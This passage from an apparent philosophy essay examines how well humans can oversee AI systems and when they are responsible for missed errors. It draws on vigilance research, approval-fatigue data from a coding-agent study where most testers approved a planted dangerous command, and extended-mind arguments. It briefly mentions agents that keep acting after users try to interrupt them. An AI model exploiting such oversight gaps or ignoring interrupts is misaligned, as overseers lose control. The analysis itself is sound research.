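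*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer and records its steps. People reading the usual long record missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

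An overseer's sincere belief that she checked carefully is therefore weak evidence that she did. Programming differs from deciding benefit claims, but the reviewer's errors resemble the silent faults more than the visible ones, because there is no visible failure when the system wrongly refuses someone's rent money.

### Attention that declines

Researchers still disagree about why vigilance declines (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026, *Advances in vigilance research*). Signal detection theory separates two possible changes in an observer. She may get worse at telling signals from other events, or she may start to need more evidence before she reports one. Her ability to tell them apart, called sensitivity, is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of signals she reports, F is the share of other events she wrongly reports as signals, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve.

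Suppose she begins by catching 80 per cent of signals and raising false alarms on 10 per cent of other events, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. An hour later she catches only 60 per cent. If her false alarms have dropped to 3 per cent, d′ is still 2.1 and she has only become more cautious about reporting signals. If they have stayed at 10 per cent, d′ has fallen to 1.5 and she has become worse at telling signals from other events.

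She may also have stopped looking for a while, which lowers both figures. One analysis described in *The vigilance decrement* found lower sensitivity, more caution and more lapses of this kind. Other researchers applied the same method to a larger data set and found evidence for lapses instead of lower sensitivity. This matters for responsibility because people seem to have more control over where they look and how much evidence they demand than over how well they see.

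Money can also affect the decline. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) gave 36 people $18 each and had them press a key for pictures of cities but not for the occasional mountain. When every wrong press cost 25 cents, performance declined over ten minutes as usual. It declined less when a mistake on one specially marked mountain would cost the whole $18, especially among people who had already done the other version, so the usual decline was not simply a matter of attention running out.

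*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) discusses a finding that people reading mammograms for signs of cancer showed no such decline. High stakes may also explain this finding. But the radar observers had high stakes too, so although motivation helps, it doesn't keep anyone's attention constant.

### Rare errors and reliable systems

People detect fewer signals when signals are rare, even at the start of a session. In one experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, the share of displays containing a target varied between 2 and 36 per cent, and people made more correct detections and more false alarms when targets were common. One explanation is that observers start out expecting too many signals, then report them less often as they learn the true rate. This is sensible if the aim is to be right on average, but it makes people more likely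 to miss the rare signals.

A better system can be harder to oversee. The reviewer checks 120 random files a day and encounters about ten errors. If the agency improves the system until only one decision in 600 is wrong, she will encounter about one error a week.

Over-reliance concerns what people believe about the system rather than how often they expect a signal. Someone who relies too much on a tool may look at evidence of an error and still accept the tool's answer. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts or failed to act on problems the system had missed. Error rates were around 55 per cent, even though the pilots had the information they needed to catch the mistake. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve AI users, one of whom described examining a system's work at first,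 then handing the work over to the system once it seemed to be doing a good job.

Frequent false alarms can make people trust a monitoring tool too little. In April 2025, two men allegedly carried firearms through the AI scanners at the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where staff searched the people the scanners flagged. One suggested explanation is that the staff were tired and no longer trusted a scanner that kept flagging harmless visitors.

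### Too little time, information or practice

Some failures happen however attentive the overseer is. Bainbridge argued that only a reliable automatic response can handle faults that develop within seconds, and that if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. AI agents create similar problems in offices. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes cases where the user regains control only after a consequential action has begun or finished, and cases where the agent continues after the user has tried to interrupt it.

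People with plenty of time to review may still lack the information they need to find errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. Bainbridge described a version of this problem in industrial plants, where an automatic controller compensates for a developing fault and hides it until the fault is out of control. Other faults are visible only across many decisions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across decisions, such as unfairness between groups. If the benefits system refuses one group of claimants slightly too often, the reviewer could read every file carefully and find nothing wrong in any of them.

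Skill also fades without use. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target, and that an expert who only watches can turn into a beginner. Operators who are out of practice then have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need their skill most. There is less evidence about AI. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that her coding skills were getting rusty because AI now generated all her code, and the World Economic Forum article includes the question of when a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts would lose the ability to sense what is missing. Neither source measures how much skill people lose, or how quickly.

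### What the arrangement lets a person change

How much an overseer can do also depends on her place in the process. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) analyse this using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can stop at certain points, ask an outside source (the "oracle") a question, and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person, and a question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, not counting the person's power to halt everything.

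The paper then defines three arrangements. In trivial monitoring, the machine makes no real queries, so the person can only let it finish or stop it. In an endpoint action, it makes exactly one query, and the person's answer is the output. In an involved interaction, it makes several, with no limit fixed in advance. In the table, x is the case, h is what the machine computes and f is the person's judgement. The route planner is Chiodo and colleagues' example, and the last column applies the definitions to the benefits office.

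| Arrangement | Output | Route planner | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | h(x), or nothing | Driver takes or ignores one route | Reviewer releases or holds a decision |
| Endpoint action | f(h(x)) | Driver picks from several routes | Reviewer decides the claim from the system's summary |
| Involved interaction | Each step depends on earlier answers | Driver answers questions while the system plans | Reviewer settles disputed facts while the system works |

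Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where possible, because it gives people more chances to notice problems and bring in their own values. But an arrangement's formal type doesn't show whether a human could do the job. Answering twenty yes-or-no questions is roughly equivalent, computationally, to making one choice among 2²⁰ options, but nobody can choose sensibly from a list of more than a million. An arrangement can also be weaker than it looks. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice treated a lender's decisions as solely automated because the lender relied so heavily on an agency's credit score, although a person formally had the last word.

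The paper sorts failures into five groups: the AI components, the workflow, the interface, the human overseer, and outside circumstances such as bad laws. Only one group concerns the overseer herself, and even that one includes fatigue and overload, which depend on how others organise her work.

A fatal crash in March 2018 involved several of these problems at once. An Uber test car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. Its system detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified her for 4.1 seconds, and first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before the collision, about the time a person takes to react. The employee had been looking down for six seconds, allegedly at a phone. The employee bore all the criminal and civil liability, and Uber bore none. Chiodo and colleagues warn against making overseers scapegoats in this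 way.

They also argue that a trade-off is unavoidable. The more often a person and a machine exchange answers, the more influence the person has, but the harder it becomes to tell whose contribution caused a failure. This is plausible for long exchanges, but "unavoidable" may be too strong. If a system is deterministic and keeps a full log, investigators can change one human answer, rerun the system and see whether the outcome changes.

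### What approval rates show

Many AI agents ask for permission before taking certain actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 per cent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have both named "approval fatigue" as a weakness of this kind of oversight.

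A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading requests. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99 per cent. A reviewer who rejects the 10 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones approves 97 per cent. So does a reviewer who rejects 30 at random, and that reviewer will probably stop none of the dangerous ones. To tell these reviewers apart, one has to know which requests they rejected.

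Anthropic also found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. This suggests that they examine some things closely, though they may reject a plan because they want something else.

A controlled experiment gives much better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, so the danger was usually detectable.

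Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with that automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But even if people are several times more careful with their own files, many dangerous commands would still get through.

### When difficulty becomes inability

Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, so the result would be the same whether 143 people always read such requests and 910 never do, or everyone reads about one in seven. Neither possibility implies that a tester who approved the command was unable to reject it. The testers were professionals and had the command in front of them. Vigilance research has the same limitation. Hemmerich and colleagues note that the decline in vigilance may be clearer in groups than in individuals.

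Having to catch every error is different. Suppose the reviewer notices 90 per cent of the errors in the files she checks, and that her misses are independent. With ten errors a day, her chance of catching them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, in a day and 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, in a five-day week. Even at 99 per cent, she would have practically no chance of catching all 2,200 errors in a year. She cannot catch them all, even though she could have caught any one of them.

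She could still catch every error in a week by luck. But being able to do something seems to require reasonable reliability. Requiring a guarantee would be too strict, because she sometimes misses an error and so would count as unable to catch even one. A ninety per cent chance of catching the error in a given file is surely enough for her to have a duty to look for it. Half a per cent is too low for a duty to have a perfect week, though there is no sharp line between the two cases.

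Lack of time or information can make it impossible for a person to catch even one error. Uber's warning came too late for anyone to prevent the crash, and nobody can detect bias between groups from one claimant's file. But responsibility depends partly on exactly what the person was unable to do. The Uber employee could not respond to the warning in time but could have been watching the road, although 19 minutes with nothing to do would have made that difficult. A reviewer who has lost the skill to judge claims is also unable to catch errors in them, but whether she is to blame for losing that skill depends on whether she had a chance to practise.

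Fatigue, rarity and over-reliance usually reduce blame without removing the ability to monitor. How much they reduce it depends on whether people who were really trying would also have failed. It is not enough that most people fail, just as it is no defence for a speeding driver that most others were speeding too. The radar observers' record supports an excuse better than the testers' does, because we know the observers had good reason to try. One missed error is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer was careless. Stronger evidence would be that she never opened the file, or that she caught half the errors in files where colleagues caught 90 per cent.

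The evidence is also relevant to the nurse who forgets to clean her hands, although watching a display differs from remembering a task. Interruptions and feedback helped Mackworth's observers, but telling them to concentrate did not. Similarly, the nurse cannot decide to remember at the moment she forgets, because she would already have to remember the task to make that decision. She can arrange a reminder beforehand if she knows that she tends to forget and has some way of being reminded.

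## Whether a tool can extend a person's responsibility

The last step of the central argument goes from "the tool makes it possible for her to monitor this" to "she is responsible for it". Being able to monitor something does not by itself create a duty to do it, but the benefits reviewer's job already gives her a pro tanto duty to check each of the 600 decisions. For most of them, only a lack of time stops checking from being what she ought to do all things considered. A tool that points out the doubtful files removes part of that obstacle.

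For someone in a role like hers, the step therefore depends on whether the tool makes *her* able to monitor. A tool that detects problems does not give her that ability if its alerts never reach her.

### Knowing, understanding and responding

To deal properly with a wrong decision, the reviewer has to know that something may be wrong with it, understand why that matters, and have the power to correct it. Rational responsibility requires all three abilities, and a tool can extend one without extending the others.

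The flagging tool mainly extends her knowledge. It might pick out a refusal because the claimant's recorded income does not match their tax return. To understand why the mismatch matters, she has to see that the rules treat irregular earnings differently and that a wrong refusal could make a family lose its home. Software can display the rule, but she still has to recognise it as a reason to reverse this decision. Her power to respond includes the authority to reverse decisions and the time to do it. Tools can extend this power too, for instance by delaying a payment stop until she has looked at the file.

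Suppose a nurse's badge buzzes whenever she reaches a bedside without having cleaned her hands. She already understands why clean hands matter, and there is a dispenser on the wall. She only needed to be reminded at the right moment, so once she notices the buzz, she can no longer say that she forgot.

### Tools as parts of a mind

The strongest case for treating a tool's abilities as a person's own comes from the philosophy of mind. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game where players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player takes about 300 milliseconds to choose the rotate button and turn a shape on the screen, but about 1,000 to turn it in her imagination. Players often press the button just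 to see whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the same rotation, we would count it as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the skull.

"The Extended Mind" also applies the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he learns, and he looks up the address there. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, then Otto believed it before he opened the notebook.

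Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, sets out the conditions an external object must meet. The object and the person must affect each other and together govern her behaviour, and she must do worse without it. It must also be a reliable and constant part of her life, she must be able to consult it easily, and she must automatically accept what it supplies. If the flagging tool met these conditions, the last step of the central argument would be easy, because the reviewer would herself have noticed whatever the tool detected, and ignoring a flag would be like ignoring an error she had seen herself.

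Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, apply the idea to AI. They define a cognitive extender as an external object or program that works so closely with a person's own thinking that she loses the whole benefit if it is removed, and possibly more if her own skill has faded in the meantime. They write A[E] for a person A whom E extends, A + E for a person and a system that work side by side, and A ← E for a person whom a system has replaced. Someone who sends a novel to a translation program and accepts the result has handed the job over. Someone who knows a little of both languages and works through the text with the program, correcting its mistakes, may translate better than either could alone. She is an example of A[E], because the program has no autonomy and she is still the one translating.

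Hernández-Orallo and Vold think that people extended in this way would plausibly remain responsible for what they do, and that companies could exploit this. Where the law forbids an autonomous system or requires a human in the loop, a company could give the job to an employee with an extender, and the extender's maker could put the responsibility on the user.

### Devices that remove an excuse or create one

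Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, argue that an extender can change whether it is right to hold a person responsible at all. On their account, a moral agent can choose freely, can work out from moral reasons what she ought to do, and has the motivation and ability to do it. They imagine devices that cause people to gain or lose one of these capacities, at least in some part of their lives. Most of these devices are hypothetical, although much of the technology for them exists.

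Three of the stories end well, with a device helping someone so that they no longer have an excuse in situations where they struggled before. Mari has borderline personality disorder so severe that she cannot make free choices, and a "smart" shirt helps her control her impulses. Riku often fails to notice that he has upset someone because he cannot read other people's emotions. A helmet that detects emotions in faces and voices gives him the information he needs to decide what to do. Lisa knows what she ought to do but is too depressed to begin, until a pump that tracks her mood releases chemicals that restore her motivation.

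In three other stories, a device creates an excuse. Reko starts using an assistant device to organise his crowded days and gradually finds that his choices come from it. Jari's memory aid feeds him vivid scenes that never happened, and he bases his moral reasoning on them. Sari, tired of the effort of being good, buys a "moral enhancer" to take over difficult decisions. At first she acts as well as ever, but the prompts do not feel like her own and she loses the motivation to follow them. According to Telakivi and colleagues, our judgement of these people should depend on whether they chose to use the device and knew the risks. This resembles the tracing test for the student who went to the cinema instead of writing his paper.

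The case of Ilari shows what a person may lose when a device extends his responsibility. Ilari is a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes has anxiety attacks and bullies his teammates. His coach praises him when he manages to stay calm and does not blame him when he fails. Then he gets a smartwatch that detects oncoming attacks and reminds him how to calm down. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that without the watch, he needs heroic effort to behave with ordinary decency, and that the watch removes this burden. He therefore deserves less praise for staying calm than before, and more blame if he ignores the watch and hits someone.

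The stories also raise the question of what counts as part of a person. It seems natural to count the device as part of the agent in the good cases, and as an outside force that suppresses her in the bad ones. Telakivi and colleagues defend this difference by starting from the capacities that make someone a moral agent. They count whatever helps to make up those capacities as part of the agent and exclude whatever blocks them. But the boundary then depends on how things turn out, so we cannot use it to determine in advance whether a new device will extend anyone's responsibility. To determine that, we have to ask directly whether the person can choose, deliberate and act when she uses it.

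The successful devices also all supply either knowledge, like Riku's helmet, or power, like Mari's shirt and Lisa's pump. None of them supplies an understanding of why other people matter. Riku already wants to take their feelings into account, and Lisa already knows what she ought to do. Sari tries to hand over her moral judgement, and it goes badly. This proves little by itself, because writers choose how their thought experiments end. Riku's helmet could have misread faces, and Sari could have learned from her device. But the pattern fits the other side's main argument, that a person cannot hand over judgement.

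### The view that judgement stays with the person

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that AI systems trained by optimisation are instruments, however sophisticated, and that instruments cannot follow norms. To follow norms, an agent must be able to treat some boundaries as non-negotiable and stop when she is about to cross one. In Sarma's view, a system that maximises a single score can do neither, because it treats every value as a number to trade against the others. If accuracy is worth 100 points, such a system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction. The person who works with the system must therefore supply all the normative judgement.

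This makes time pressure particularly harmful. Sarma describes doctors, engineers and lawyers who check AI output under quotas and end up looking only for the expected format and features. They still sign off the work, but nobody exercises judgement any more.

The claim about optimisation is open to doubt. Training rewards a language model for some outputs over others, but the finished model does not choose each answer by calculating which would earn the highest reward. Experiments are needed to determine whether training can produce something that works like a firm boundary. Evolution and upbringing also work partly through reward and punishment, and we do not conclude from this that people lack firm principles. Still, the practical conclusion is stronger than the argument for it. A family that has lost its rent money cannot demand a justification from the flagging tool, and hearing that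 "the tool didn't flag it" does not help them judge whether the refusal was right.

Sarma also requires independent checking of every AI output that has serious consequences. The reviewer cannot have that duty, since 600 proper checks would take her five days. But the agency could have it, because it could hire four more reviewers or automate fewer decisions. Sarma does want organisations to invest in checking in proportion to their use of AI.

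Babushkina's account in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* is more useful to someone who already has the tool. She describes AI as a plug that replaces one part of a person's deliberation. Suppose you are deciding whether to adopt an animal you cannot see. Your only information is the percentage likelihood that it is a dog, given by a classifier advertised as highly accurate. Every wolf in the classifier's training pictures was standing in snow, so it recognises wolves by the snow in the background, but you do not know this. It might therefore classify a wolf photographed on grass as a dog.

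Philosophers usually ask who is to blame if the animal turns out to be a wolf and bites someone. Babushkina calls this responsibility *for* a decision and thinks it leaves out responsibility *in* making one, which concerns how a person thinks before she acts. Someone who is ready to take the blame afterwards may have done nothing to prevent the harm.

In Babushkina's example, you should adopt the animal only if it is a dog. You cannot see whether it is, so you need a good reason to believe it is, and your only evidence comes from the classifier. If the classifier's output is not a good reason, you do not know enough to decide. You can then look for other evidence, leave the animal where it is, or knowingly take a risk. Babushkina concludes that anyone who uses AI output in a moral decision has an obligation to evaluate that output as a reason. They owe this to the people the decision could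 harm, and perhaps also to themselves.

On this account, using AI does not excuse anyone. Babushkina points out that it is not like having a gun to one's head, and that a person may be to blame for letting her own judgement decay unless someone deceived or forced her. A tool therefore extends responsibility in a direction that the central argument overlooks. As well as the errors it helps her find, the reviewer now has to answer for how much weight she gives its flags. (If she has no means of evaluating them, the question becomes when it is reasonable to defer.)

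### Does the tool have to be part of her mind?

The conditions for an extended mind conflict with this obligation. *AI as IA* (2025) discusses a man called Theodore, who carries a moral adviser on his phone and always accepts its advice without hesitation. Critics say that he is not doing his own moral reasoning. A defender of the extended mind can reply that he is, since the adviser has become part of his mind. But this reply works only because Theodore never questions the advice, which is what worries the critics. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies automatic acceptance as the most common failure of teams of people and AI, and concludes that people who use a language model well consult it rather than extend their minds into it.

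Otto can safely accept what his notebook contains because he wrote it himself, whereas the reviewer did not write the flags. Clark seems to have recognised this kind of problem, since *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that he recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits for deciding which mental work to leave to AI. The advice is sensible, but the tool resembles Otto's notebook less the more critically the reviewer treats it.

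The flagging tool also works too independently. Nyholm reports that Vold and Chalmers doubt whether highly autonomous systems can extend a mind. He gives the example of the man who placed the stones for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016. The man went through the motions of beating a champion, which he could have done while hardly knowing how to play, but he deserved no praise for the victory. Similarly, the flagging tool has sorted all 600 decisions before the reviewer starts work. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes five levels of integration between people and AI. The flagging tool seems to belong on the second, where AI organises information and the person keeps control of goals and evaluation. Shi says the highest level, where an AI system is truly part of a person's thinking, has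 not been established.

The flagging tool is probably not part of the reviewer's mind, but her responsibility does not depend on whether it is. A smoke alarm works by itself, and nobody thinks it is part of a householder's mind. Yet a parent who hears it and goes back to sleep is to blame for what happens to the children, and could not have been if no alarm had sounded. Telakivi and colleagues cite Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, who argue similarly that the main questions about responsibility and autonomy are the same whether a device is part of a person's thinking or only influences it. Praise may work differently. The man who placed AlphaGo's stones earned no praise for its moves, but he would have been responsible for putting a stone in the wrong place.

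A defender of extension can therefore agree with Sarma that judgement stays with the person, while holding that the tool extends what she knows and can do and so makes her responsible for judging more cases. Sarma's side can answer that the tool's contribution is not so easily separated from judgement. If the agency trained the tool on decisions that earlier reviewers reversed, its flags reflect what those reviewers thought was wrong, and errors they never recognised will stay unflagged. This gives the reviewer good reason to read some unflagged files as well, but it does not refute the claim that her responsibility has grown.

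Others take the idea of an extended mind further than Clark and Chalmers did. If a person and a tool form one system, perhaps the system is responsible, either together with the person or in her place. *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy* (2010) explores this possibility, and Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, defends a version of it. A man with a gun can do things he could not do without it, so Hanson treats the man and the gun together as the subject that acts, and holds the combination responsible. To the objection that nobody punishes guns or computers, Hanson replies that courts establish guilt before they consider punishment, and argues that punishment therefore cannot be what makes something responsible.

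The reply is fair, but a better objection is that the combination of reviewer and tool can justify a decision to a claimant only through the reviewer. Calling the combination responsible therefore gives the claimant nobody new to ask, and it may give the reviewer an excuse. Hanson is more convincing about remedies. When a court suspends a reckless driver's licence, it breaks up a dangerous combination of person and car. Similarly, an agency whose reviewers keep missing errors might do better to change how they use the tool than to discipline them individually.

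### The reviewer with a flagging tool

Suppose the agency has improved its system, so that 30 of the day's 600 decisions are wrong instead of 50, and has given the reviewer a tool that flags 60 decisions, 24 of which are wrong. A proper check still takes 4 minutes, so the flagged files take up 240 of her 480 minutes. In the other 240 she can check 60 of the 540 unflagged files. The 540 files contain the 6 errors the tool missed, so 60 chosen at random will include 6 × 60/540, or about 0.67, of them on average. If she recognises every error in the files she opens, she can expect to correct 24.67 errors, compared with about 6 if she checked 120 files at random without the tool.

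She does this well only if she uses her own judgement. Suppose that every decision is a yes or no, and that she accepts the flags as readily as Theodore accepts his advice. She reverses all 60 flagged decisions without reading them, which corrects 24 errors but makes 36 correct decisions wrong. With the 6 errors that the tool missed, 42 decisions are now wrong, 12 more than if she had not intervened.

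The flags are still good evidence. Of the flagged decisions, 40 per cent are wrong, compared with 1.1 per cent of the others, so a flagged decision is 36 times as likely to be wrong. A flag is therefore an excellent reason to review a decision, but a poor reason to reverse it. Babushkina doubts that AI output is a reason for belief and compares relying on it to asking a random passer-by. That is too pessimistic if the agency has measured these rates on its own recent cases, but it is a fair warning about an untested tool.

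The table shows what the reviewer is responsible for if she checks the flagged files and then a random sample of the others.

| Errors | Number | Answerable? | Blameworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In flagged files | 24 | Yes, for each one she lets stand | Only if she skips or skims the file |
| In the unflagged files she opens | 0.67 on average | Yes, for each one she lets stand | Only if she skims the file |
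| In the unflagged files she has no time for | 5.33 on average | Not for the error, only for how she chose her sample | No |

The tool makes the biggest difference to the flagged files. If she had checked 120 files at random, about 19 of these 24 errors would have been in files she never opened, and lack of time would have excused her. Now that she checks the flagged files, she no longer has that excuse. But if she notices 90 per cent of the errors in the files she checks, she will still miss two or three of the 24 on an average day, however hard she tries. The claimants affected can ask why she thought the refusal was right, and she may be able to show that any careful reviewer could have made the same mistake.

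She is neither answerable nor blameworthy for the errors in the 480 files she has no time to open. As before, she owes those claimants only an account of how she chose which files to open, and she can now add that the tool had not flagged theirs. If a claimant asks why the decision was wrong, or why there is only one reviewer, the agency must answer.

If she instead finishes the flagged files and goes home at midday, she is to blame for denying every claimant with an unflagged file the one-in-nine chance that it would be in her sample. Because the chance was only one in nine, no claimant can say that she would have found the error in his file.

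The sample also shows her what the tool misses. In 20 working days she can expect to find about 13 unflagged errors. If most of them concern self-employed claimants, which she could not have learned from the flags, she should check more of those claimants' files. Once she knows about the pattern, "the tool hadn't flagged it" is a weaker answer to the next self-employed claimant who complains.

### Conditions for extension, and how they fail

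A tool extends a person's responsibility when it enables her to fulfil a duty she already had but couldn't fulfil. For this to happen, she must gain real knowledge, understand what it means, be able to respond, and remain in control of how she uses the tool. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

A person can be able to check decisions without having a duty to do so. Suppose a colleague who handles parking permits can see the flags on his screen. He once worked in benefits and could reopen a case with two clicks, so he is as able as the reviewer to check the flagged decisions. But nobody has asked him to and he has not offered, so he is not responsible for checking them. If he happened to notice a disastrous refusal, he should tell someone, as anyone should.

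A tool can also fail to provide knowledge. If a fault makes it flag 60 files at random, those files will contain about 3 errors, and the 60 other files the reviewer opens will contain about 3 more. She will find about 6 errors, the same number as without the tool, although she may feel much better informed. She is not to blame for the errors she misses unless she had some reason to suspect the fault, such as finding 3 errors among 60 flags day after day.

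If the agency replaces her with a temporary worker who knows nothing about benefits law, understanding is missing. He sees the same flags and has the same authority to reverse decisions, but he cannot tell the 24 wrong ones from the 36 right ones. His position is much like that of the man who placed AlphaGo's stones. He can be held responsible for opening the files and pressing the buttons, but the agency must answer for giving him the job.

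Too many flags can leave a reviewer without the power to respond. If a more cautious tool flags 300 files and catches all 30 errors, she knows more than before, but checking every flagged file would take 1,200 minutes. She has time to check 120 of them and can expect to find 12 errors. Her responsibility has grown, because she could expect to find only 6 before, but by much less than if she could find all 30.

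She lacks control if the software reverses every flagged decision unless she objects within ten seconds. She has the flags, knows the law and has the formal authority to object, but like Reko she no longer makes the decisions. If she could have refused this arrangement, or could still report that it is unworkable, she is answerable for not doing so. She is not to blame for the individual decisions she had too little time to judge.

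Even a successful extension lasts only as long as the tool works. If the flagging tool breaks down for a day, the reviewer can again expect to find only about 6 errors, and nobody can fairly blame her for missing the other 24. She may find fewer than a reviewer who has never used the tool, if that reviewer has learned to pick out doubtful files without help. Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who gets around the city very well with a navigation app and would be almost lost without it.

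## Responsibility when it is rational to defer to the tool

The benefits reviewer can check a flag by opening the file, but many people who work with information systems have no way to check the information they receive. A pilot in thick cloud has to rely on the instruments, and a police officer who looks up a number plate has to rely on the register of stolen cars. They usually have very good reason to do so, but occasionally the information is false and acting on it leads to disaster. If relying on the system was sensible, the user is not obviously responsible for the result.

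### An argument that the user is not responsible

The philosopher van den Hoven, in *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, warns that computers may stretch their users to a point where "their cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". People may come to depend on their tools so heavily that they can no longer think for themselves about what is right or account to others for what they did. Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, sets out his argument in order to criticise it. It runs roughly as follows:

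1. The user depends on the system for claims that she cannot check.
2. Her working conditions prevent her from questioning the system when she has to act.
3. She therefore has to believe what it reports without knowing the grounds for it, so she lacks intellectual autonomy.
4. Without intellectual autonomy, she cannot decide for herself what to do or fully justify it to others, so she lacks moral autonomy too.
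5. Someone who lacks moral autonomy is not morally responsible for the harm that results.

The first step uses the philosopher John Hardwig's idea of epistemic dependence. A person is epistemically dependent on an expert when she has good reason to accept the expert's claim but cannot assess it herself. Hardwig gives the example of relying on physicists for his belief in relativity theory. He has good reason to believe that they have good reason to believe it, and it would be irrational for him to withhold belief until he had checked the equations.

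The second step says that the user works in what van den Hoven calls an epistemic niche. As Rooksby summarises it, a niche meets four conditions:

- **Inscrutability.** Nobody can monitor everything the computers are doing, because parts of the system are inaccessible or there is too much to follow.
- **Pressure.** The user has to make a decision, has very little time, and cannot get help from outside.
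- **Error.** The system may contain a flawed model of the world, programming bugs, or faults that emerge only when several systems interact, and testing cannot exclude them all.
- **Opacity.** For these reasons, the user cannot question the system in the way people question a human expert to find out whether the expert is reliable.

Van den Hoven calls a user who is dependent on a system and confined to such a niche "epistemically enslaved" to it. The reviewer is not in this position when she has four minutes and a file to read. But suppose she spends one day a month at the agency's emergency desk, which serves people who need money the same day. She has two minutes for each person. The system marks one man's identity papers as forged, she cannot see why, and no colleague is free. She refuses him the money, although his papers are genuine, and he spends the night outdoors. On van den Hoven's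 argument, she helped to cause this but is not morally responsible for it.

The claim that she *has to* believe the system rests on the view, shared by most philosophers, that people cannot simply choose what to believe. Her training has taught her to treat the system's reports as accurate. When she reads "forged" on the screen, she believes it much as she would believe it was raining if she looked out of the window and saw rain.

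### Rooksby's objections

Rooksby first replies that this kind of dependence is very common. We rely on engineers when we believe that the building we work in will stay up, though we could not usefully cross-examine them and they may have made a mistake. Depending on an expert already meets every condition for a niche except time pressure. If such dependence cancelled responsibility, people would be responsible for much less than we normally think, and Rooksby would count as enslaved to her mechanic and her glasses.

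This objection accepts that users are dependent but denies that dependence has such drastic effects. It does not refute the idea that dependence sometimes excuses users. If a mechanic fits faulty brakes and the car hits someone, we usually don't blame the driver, because she had no reason to suspect the brakes. Ordinary ignorance explains the excuse well enough, and nobody would add that she had lost her status as a moral agent.

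Rooksby argues that ordinary equipment sometimes fails through no fault of its designer or builder, in reply to the objection that computers are different because a mechanic can take the blame and a computer can't.

Another objection concerns the claim that the user is compelled to believe. Rooksby borrows the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing something, which is feeling that it is true, and accepting it, which is deciding to use it as a premise in one's reasoning. An air traffic controller may see a plane heading for a runway that the system shows as clear. She can believe that the runway is not clear and still accept that it is, because the system is generally more reliable than she is. If there is a collision, her defence is that it was rational to defer, not that she had no choice.

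That change of defence matters a great deal for answerability because the controller, unlike a person who was compelled, has reasons to give, and other people can examine them. They might ask how reliable the system had been, or why she did not delay the plane.

Rooksby's last objection is that a user may be free to choose what to do even when she has no real choice about what to accept. The reviewer has no grounds for rejecting the verdict that the papers are forged. But if the rules allow her to give anyone a voucher for a night in a hostel, she can refuse the man the money and still keep him off the street. On this view, a user can lose intellectual autonomy without losing moral autonomy. Rooksby concedes that the objection doesn't help where the system issues an order and the user has no reasonable alternative.

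### The police officers and the stolen car

In Rooksby's main example, taken from van den Hoven, French police officers shot and killed the driver of a car that their computer system wrongly listed as stolen. The system had not recommended any action. Rooksby is willing to grant that the officers were epistemically enslaved about whether the car was stolen. But they still had discretion over how to respond, and she assumes that they had less deadly options. She concludes that they are answerable for the shooting even if they are not responsible for their false belief, and she leaves open how much they are to blame.

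She relies on a test from the philosopher Ronald Milo. Ignorance is a valid excuse if the person could not have avoided the act, given their ignorance, and could not reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance. The officers may meet the second condition, but they do not meet the first.

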